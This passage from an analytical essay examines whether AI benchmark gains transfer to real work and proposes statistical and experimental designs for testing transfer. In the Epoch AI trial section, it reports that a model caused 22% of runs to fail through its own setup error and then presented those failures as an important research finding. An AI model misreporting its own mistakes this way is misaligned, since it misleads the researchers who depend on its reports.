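Ho and colleagues tested whether the method behind the ECI could predict these horizons. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that METR had tested and checked it on the rest. The resulting formula, with the horizon $T$ in minutes and capability $C$ on their original scale, is

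$$T = \exp(3.69\,C - 4.58).$$

The combined capability scale explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon. GPQA Diamond alone explained 75%, and the median for single benchmarks was 62%. Some benchmarks did better than the combined scale, including FrontierMath at 97%, but they had only about half as many models in common with METR's data. Predictions from SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, had larger errors than guessing the average horizon for every model. This is surprising because the test resembles METR's tasks, and it suggests that a broad set of scores can be more informative than a single test similar to the target.

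The samples were small, though, because the combined scale had only roughly 26 models in common with METR's data, which left about ten for the check. The models also differed widely. The formula gives a horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5, and when horizons vary by a factor of almost fifty, even a rough measure will explain most of the variance. The ten best models of the time were within 0.2 units of one another, or a factor of about two in horizon. A good fit across the whole range therefore doesn't mean that the index can predict which of two leading models will manage longer tasks.

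This is fairly good evidence that benchmark scores predict performance on longer tasks outside the index. It can't show causal transfer, because developers have also trained models directly on long software tasks. A horizon measured mostly on software also may not apply to other work.

### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

Epoch AI tested models on a wider range of tasks from its own staff's work, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks. Hong and colleagues report that models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that involved judgement or picking up a style from examples.

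Some of the failures were mistakes a careful researcher would probably have caught. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's chart style but designed a chart so crowded that it was hard to read.

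The two leading models scored 65% in October, but this doesn't mean a model can save 65% of an employee's time. The models may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones, and someone still has to find and fix their mistakes.

According to Hong, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% in the November round and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although their ECI scores were almost equal. Neither model met Epoch AI's standard for employees on any task. In October their predecessors had tied at 65%, so models with similar ECI scores performed equally well on work tasks in one round and 17 points apart in the next. Some of that gap may be luck, because with as few as 11 tasks, one complete success in place of a complete failure would move the average by 9 points. But the gap is large enough that an employer choosing between these models would be unwise to rely on the ECI alone.

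The ranking also depends on the kind of work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law, biology and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was poor at software engineering. Lee found that its predecessor had a similar profile on ordinary benchmarks. Uneven abilities on benchmarks can therefore persist in more realistic work, as expected if abilities are only partly interchangeable.

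On research tasks in the November round, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. In the card game Earthborne Rangers, the July models similarly kept using the same few decks, even though they had many games to try others. Research planning and a card game have little subject matter in common, so this may be a general weakness in exploring alternatives and judging results. Models could score better on questions with a single checkable answer and still have this weakness.

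No model met the standard on any task, but this result understates what the models can do. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Epoch AI had also removed a simple chart-making task before publishing the October results, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try and Epoch AI had partly automated it. If researchers remove each task that models master, models will fail every task that remains, however much other work they can do.

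### Freelance projects and expert tasks

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human judges compare each agent's result with a paid professional's and decide whether a client would accept the agent's work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects (38), up from 2.5% (six) for the best agent when the index was released.

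Better models explain only part of this rise, because the newer agents also had a better set-up. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes a virtual computer with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours of computing time per project, and a second agent that criticised the work as a demanding client might. This set-up doesn't explain differences among the newer models that used it, such as the gap between Claude Opus 4.8 (8.3%) and GPT-5.5 (6.3%).

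OpenAI's GDPval benchmark gives a much more favourable picture. It also uses realistic tasks from many jobs and was built with help from experts. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* reports that GPT-5.2 reached parity with industry experts on GDPval soon after its release, while the economic effects of AI remained muted. Anson Ho, who wrote the essay, also tried to automate his own work at Epoch AI, and the AI failed at every task he gave it.

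GPT-5.2 matched experts on one benchmark, while even Claude Fable 5 succeeded on fewer than one project in six on the other. Both contain realistic work, so the type of work and the amount of context probably matter a lot too. Many projects in the Remote Labor Index require images, sound or three-dimensional models, which are harder for systems trained mostly on text. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Epoch AI argues that progress on tests of this kind will correlate with usefulness, but that their tasks are too self-contained to indicate full automation. An employee usually has to find out what a client wants, work with unfinished material and keep a project consistent over weeks, and a test that supplies all the necessary information in advance leaves out much of this.

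Neither benchmark can show whether training in one area improved work in another, because developers can train models separately for each kind of work that customers pay for. The Remote Labor Index is somewhat better evidence of transfer where its projects use unusual software or formats that developers have little reason to train for, but its overall percentage combines those projects with the rest.

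### Code that has to pass review

In software engineering, code can pass every automatic test and still be unacceptable to a project's maintainers because it is hard to read, repeats existing code or ignores the project's conventions. RLVR rewards passing the tests, so it may improve correctness without improving the other qualities maintainers look for.

Some newer benchmarks are designed to test these qualities. Snorkel AI, a company that builds benchmarks, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 34.7% on Senior SWE-bench, which requires the correctness and taste expected of a senior engineer. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have the same score, so the test is apparently too coarse to separate them. FrontierCode, from the company Cognition, combines difficult programming problems with the standards of production code. Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained* gives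 Anthropic's figures for the hardest FrontierCode problems. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also have scores on the Remote Labor Index.

| Model | FrontierCode, hardest problems | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 29.3% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.4% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.7% | 6.3% |

These benchmarks only approximate a maintainer's decision, because maintainers also consider whether they want a change at all and who will maintain it later. But the low scores suggest that meeting professional standards is still much harder for models than producing code that runs.

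The three models rank in the same order on production code and on freelance projects, most of which involve no programming. Two unrelated tests would put three models in the same order one time in six by chance, so this is only slight evidence that the same improvements help with both.

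## How should a claim of transfer be tested?

If a researcher trains a model on mathematics and its score on a law test rises, the model may have got better at law, or it may only have learned to give its answers in the format the grader accepts. Further training on any other subject might have raised the score too. The rise could also be luck, or the researcher may have picked the best of many results. Each step below rules out one of these alternative explanations.

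### Choosing the tests before training

The researcher should decide in advance which untrained tests will count as evidence of transfer. If training did nothing, about one in 20 tests would still show a "significant" change at the usual 5% threshold. Naming one main result beforehand, such as the average gain on all the untrained tests, avoids this problem.

Before running the tests, the researcher should also order them by their distance from the training data, so that a test can't be called "distant" just because the model improved on it. For a model trained on algebra, the order might be new algebra problems, geometry, physics, spreadsheets and contract law. If the gain shrinks with distance, the subjects probably share some skills but not others. If the gain is the same at every distance, the cause is either a very general ability or something shallow, such as answer format.

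A benchmark's name is a poor guide to how far it is from the training tasks. MedCalcBench is meant to test medical calculation, but Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues found that it largely tests whether a model can find the relevant details in a text (*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, 2026). Any training that teaches careful reading could therefore raise a model's score, and the gain could be mistaken for transfer to medicine.

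The questions should be new, to avoid contamination, and the base model should score well above zero on them. Very low starting scores made the transferability index swing so widely.

### One base model, equal computing and a direct comparison

Every copy should start from the same base model and train with the same settings. The controlled experiment by Hu and colleagues is a good template. It used the same number of problems for each subject, but the amount of compute could still differ, because a model may write much longer attempts in one subject than in another. The researcher should match total compute as well.

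The researcher should train one copy directly on the subject where they hope to see transfer. If mathematics training adds 6 points to a law test and the same amount of law training adds 12, then mathematics gave half the benefit of direct training. Both gains are on the same test, so this ratio largely avoids the problem that points on different tests aren't equivalent. The office-work experiment had no such copy.

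### A control for answer format

To measure the effect of format, the researcher can train another copy of the model on the same problems but reward any answer in the required form, right or wrong. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) describes such an experiment in mathematics. For the first 15 training steps, the copy rewarded only for format improved as fast as the one rewarded for correct answers. It then barely improved, even after 100 steps. Most of the gain in a short training run may therefore come from format.

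An easier check is to regrade the saved answers. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, did this for published pairs of base and trained models. One base model ended its answer with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while the trained model put the letter B in a marked box. Both were right, but a grader that reads only the box marked only the trained model's answer correct. On 500 school science questions, the measured gain was 30.6 points with that grader, but 9.8 points with one that accepted a clearly stated answer in either place.

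The average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0 across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, so 82% of it came from format. When language models read the answers instead, the figure was 77%. But almost none of the gain came from format for a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with a different recipe. Discounting every published gain by four fifths would therefore be wrong, especially as Lyu applied some graders to tests that the graders' developers don't use them for.

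The two controls measure different things. Lyu mentions earlier work in which rewarding any boxed expression produced about half as much gain on MATH-500 as the true reward. In Lyu's data, base models already boxed nearly all their answers on similar mathematics tests. If that was also true in the earlier work, the format reward must have done more than move answers into a box, perhaps by getting the model to finish its reasoning. Subtracting the gain of a format-trained copy may therefore remove some real improvement too, so a careful study would report results from both controls.

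### How many questions are enough?

Suppose a model can answer half of all questions of a certain kind. The standard error of its score on $n$ of them is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n}}.$$

The standard error of the difference between two independent runs is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4, times that of a single run. A test at the 5% threshold will detect a true gain 80% of the time if the gain is about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference.

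| Questions | Standard error of one score | Standard error of a difference | Detectable gain, unpaired | Detectable gain, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.1 points | 12.9 points | 36 points | 26 points |
| 200 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 14 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 6.3 | 4.4 |

Pairing means comparing the two models' answers question by question. Some questions are hard for both models, and pairing cancels out this shared difficulty. The last column uses a rule of thumb from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) that the standard error of a paired difference is usually about the same as that of a single score.

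If only the trained model solves $b$ of the questions and only the original solves $c$, the gain is $(b-c)/n$ and its standard error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

In the office-work experiment, $b$ was 77 and $c$ about 35 on the 731 software tasks. Pairing reduces the standard error of the gain from 2.2 points to 1.4, which gives a 95% interval of about 3 to 9 points.

With pairing, the number of questions needed is roughly $2/\delta^2$, where $\delta$ is the gain as a fraction. This makes it easy to check which of the gains in earlier experiments a single test could detect:

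- Huan and colleagues' RLVR model gained 15 points on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions. That is large enough to detect even without pairing.
- Xi and colleagues' agents gained an average of 3.3 points in environments they hadn't trained in. Detecting a gain of that size in one environment would take about 1,800 tasks.
- Hu and colleagues' mathematics copy lost 1.8 points outside mathematics. Detecting that would take about 6,000 questions, so they could do it only by pooling many tests.
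- A gain of 5 points on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 would tell us almost nothing.

### Repeating the answers and the training

Models often answer the same question differently on different attempts. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on AIME 2024, which has 30 questions, and found that scores varied by up to 15 points between runs. (They call this a standard deviation, but if the answers are independent, the score's standard deviation can't exceed about 9 points, so the larger figures are probably ranges.) The gains reported for several reinforcement-learning methods over one small model were within that model's variation between runs. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs on tests this small.

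Averaging helps most when combined with pairing. Wang calculates that a difference between two models on HumanEval's 164 problems normally has to reach 11 points to be significant. Pairing or averaging alone reduces this threshold to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for planning such tests. In one example with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable gain from about 12.9 points to about 6.8. The paper reports 13.2 and 7.5 because it mistakenly uses 1/9 for the variance of the paired difference, which should be 1/12 under its assumptions.

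Ten answers to one question provide less evidence than one answer to each of ten questions. Miller makes the same point about related questions, such as several about one passage of text. On one reading test, accounting for this relatedness tripled the standard error. Hu and colleagues' average treats each of the 16 attempts at an AIME or AMC problem as a separate problem. If they used the standard versions of their other two mathematics tests, the 70 AIME and AMC problems make up about 38% of the weight in the mathematics result.

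Using more questions and more answers doesn't remove random variation between training runs, so the researcher should also repeat the training with different random seeds. If the gain typically varies by 2 points between runs, this variation alone gives a comparison with one run on each side a standard error of 2.8 points. Five runs on each side reduce that to 1.3 points.

### Picking a version and reporting the result

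Training produces many intermediate versions of a model, and the researcher has to choose one. The tests used for this choice should not appear in the results. Cheng and colleagues broke this rule in their transfer matrix. The simplest way to follow it is to fix the number of training steps in advance and report the final version.

The report should give each gain in percentage points with an interval, such as "4 points, 95% interval 1 to 7". A statistically insignificant gain doesn't show that there was no transfer, because the test may have been too small to detect it. To support a claim of no transfer, the researcher has to say beforehand which changes are too small to matter and show that the whole interval lies within that range. If the limit is 2 points either way, this takes over 5,000 questions, each answered once.

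*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) combines such limits with two checks that would also suit transfer experiments. The first compares two sets of answers from the same model, where the true difference is zero, and the second compares models known to differ. If a method finds a difference in the first case or misses it in the second, its new results can't be trusted. The paper also cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

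### Testing models that already exist

Outsiders usually can't retrain a leading model and have only its scores. Those scores alone can't show that transfer caused a correlation between benchmarks, but researchers can still rule out some other explanations for it.

Comparing models released within a few months of each other removes much of the effect of general progress over time. The researcher can then subtract the score that release date and size would predict on each benchmark, and check whether the remainders still correlate across benchmarks, as Kearns did for size. The researcher should report results with and without this adjustment, since size may contribute to general ability.

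Models built from the same base are also closely related. If a leaderboard has 100 models in ten families of ten, and scores within a family correlate at 0.8, the sample carries as much information as $100/(1 + 9 \times 0.8) \approx 12$ independent models. The researcher should therefore resample whole families, not individual models, when computing intervals.

A harder test is to predict a benchmark that played no part in estimating general ability:

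1. Set aside one benchmark, along with any others that closely resemble it. Otherwise one mathematics test will simply predict another.
2. Estimate each model's general ability from the remaining benchmarks.
3. Use the older models to learn how general ability relates to scores on the missing benchmark.
4. Predict the newer models' scores, leaving out any family that appeared in step 3.
5. Compare the errors with those of simpler predictions based on release date, on size, or on the one remaining benchmark that correlates best with the missing one.
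6. Repeat this for every benchmark.

If general ability predicts benchmark scores no better than release date does, it adds little. The developer's name is also worth including as a predictor. If it makes the predictions much better, what each company chose to work on matters as well as general ability.

### Rating what each question demands

Leaving out a benchmark only works if some models have already been tested on it, so the method can't predict performance on a completely new kind of task. Zhou and colleagues' method, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), avoids this problem by rating the questions themselves on 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it takes. GPT-4o rates every question from 0 to 5 or more on each scale, following written descriptions of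 the levels. In an example from their 2025 preprint, a puzzle about where someone will look for a marble that was moved while they were away might score 4 for understanding other minds but 0 for quantitative reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks this way and gave them to 15 language models. To measure a model's ability on one scale, they took the questions that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other, and found the demand level at which the model succeeded half the time. The 18 ability scores make up the model's profile.

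One small DeepSeek reasoning model had abilities of 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2 in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K, where a typical problem requires only 2, 1 and 0 on these scales. It scored 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, a test of olympiad mathematics whose problems require 4 or 5 on some of them.

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical model for each language model to predict its success on individual questions, using the demand ratings and its past results. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a question the language model gets right receives a higher predicted probability of success than one it gets wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

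| Questions predicted | Average AUROC | Average error in the predicted probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Tasks left out of the fit | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Whole benchmarks left out of the fit | 0.75 | 0.04 |

A Llama model trained to predict success from the text of each question did about as well as the demand ratings on familiar tasks, but its AUROC fell to 0.79 on new tasks and dropped further on new benchmarks. The demand ratings therefore seem to capture something that carries over to new tasks and benchmarks. Still, an AUROC of 0.75 means that when a question the model answered correctly is paired with one it got wrong, about one pair in four is ranked in the wrong order.

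The ADeLe Team argues that this approach also avoids a weakness of factor analysis. If all models in a generation have an ability, or all lack it, factor analysis can't detect it because it causes no differences in their scores. An ADeLe profile depends only on the model's own answers, so adding other models doesn't change it.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* uses ADeLe and describes several problems with it. No question has a rating above 5, so the profiles of the strongest models depend on questions far below their limits. The tests are text-only and don't cover agents. The ability calculation also handles uneven models badly. Suppose a question demands level 4 in mathematics and level 3 in natural science, and a model with an ability of 6 in mathematics and 1 in science fails it for lack of science. ADeLe counts this as a failure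 in mathematics and ignores it when measuring science.

The levels may not mean the same thing on different scales either. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out that the original levels were not calibrated on how many people can reach them, so a 4 in logic may be rarer among people than a 4 in history. Their own calibration uses language models to estimate how the world's population would do, so it is uncertain too.

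ADeLe only describes finished models, so its accuracy doesn't show that training in one subject improves another. But its ratings of what each question demands could make training experiments more informative. If mathematics training mainly improves quantitative reasoning, scores should rise on questions whose main difficulty is quantitative and stay flat on those that mainly demand knowledge. A similar rise on both would suggest either a more general improvement or a change in format.

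### What the two readings predict

The table shows the expected result of each test in Epoch AI's deep world, which has one underlying ability, and in its contingent world, which has many separate ones.

| Test | Deep world | Contingent world | Main weakness of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one subject, test on others | Gains everywhere | No gains beyond format | Elicitation can look like a deep ability |
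| Compare with direct training | Nearly the same gain | Almost none of the direct gain | Unstable if direct training adds little |
| Order tests by distance | Gain hardly shrinks | Gain stops outside the trained subject | Distance is partly a matter of judgement |
| Compare models of one generation, with size removed | Scores still correlate clearly | Correlations fall towards zero | Companies' budgets still differ |
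| Predict a benchmark left out of the fit | General ability predicts well, and the developer's name adds little | The developer's name helps a lot | Developers may all neglect the same skills |
| Use an unusual, uncontaminated test | Scores follow general ability | Scores stay flat until developers work on the skill | Outsiders don't know what developers trained on |
| Predict individual questions from demand ratings | One overall difficulty rating does nearly as well as 18 | Separate ratings predict much better | The ratings overlap, and a language model makes them |

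The first three tests are the most informative because the researcher controls the training. The others examine finished models, and on most of these tests, spending on each skill separately could produce the results expected in the deep world. Even on an unusual test such as Earthborne Rangers, outsiders can't tell why scores rose.

### A decisive experiment

A decisive experiment would need a base model with fully public pre-training data, so that researchers can check which subjects the data covers. A model with about 7 billion parameters would keep the cost manageable. The training subjects could be competition mathematics, database queries, contract law questions with short checkable answers, and an invented language with its own grammar.

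Every copy would first learn the answer formats and the basic rules of the invented language, because Yuan and colleagues' model could reuse a strategy only where it had the basic skills. The researchers would then use reinforcement learning to train some copies on a single subject each and reward others only for answer format. Each of the five kinds of training would have five seeds, for a total of 25 runs using equal amounts of compute. Each trained model would answer 1,500 new questions in every subject.

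Let $g_{ij}$ be the gain in subject $j$ from training on subject $i$, and $f_j$ the gain in subject $j$ from format training alone. The main result would be the average, over all 12 pairs of different subjects, of

$$T_{ij} = \frac{g_{ij}-f_j}{g_{jj}-f_j}.$$

This value should be about 1 if the deep reading is correct and about 0 if the contingent reading is correct. The researchers could announce beforehand that an interval entirely above 0.5 supports the deep reading, one entirely below 0.2 supports the contingent reading, and any other result means partial transfer.

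If direct training adds 15 points beyond the effect of format and the gains vary by 2 points between seeds, the 95% interval would be about ±0.24 for each pair and roughly ±0.1 for the average of all 12 pairs. The results for the invented language would be especially informative because, apart from the basic rules, the model would have no hidden knowledge of the language for training to bring out. A gain there would therefore be good evidence that a way of working had transferred.

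The questions would probably cost more than the computing. If each run uses eight H100 graphics cards for two days at $2.50 per card per hour, the 25 runs would cost about $24,000. A program could generate the invented-language questions, but people would have to write the other 4,500, which would add $135,000 at $30 each.

The design has several weak points. Subtracting the format gain may remove some real improvement, so the researchers should also publish the result without the subtraction. If direct training in a subject adds only a few points, the ratios for that subject will be meaningless, and a pilot run should check for this. All four subjects have checkable answers, so the experiment couldn't show whether training helps with tasks such as writing or management. Two days of training is short, and transfer might grow or turn into forgetting later.

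The largest uncertainty is whether a small model's results apply to much larger ones. Lyu's findings changed completely between 7 and 32 billion parameters, though the training recipe changed too. Repeating only the mathematics and format experiments on a 32-billion-parameter model would take ten runs and cost roughly $45,000, if compute rises in proportion to model size.
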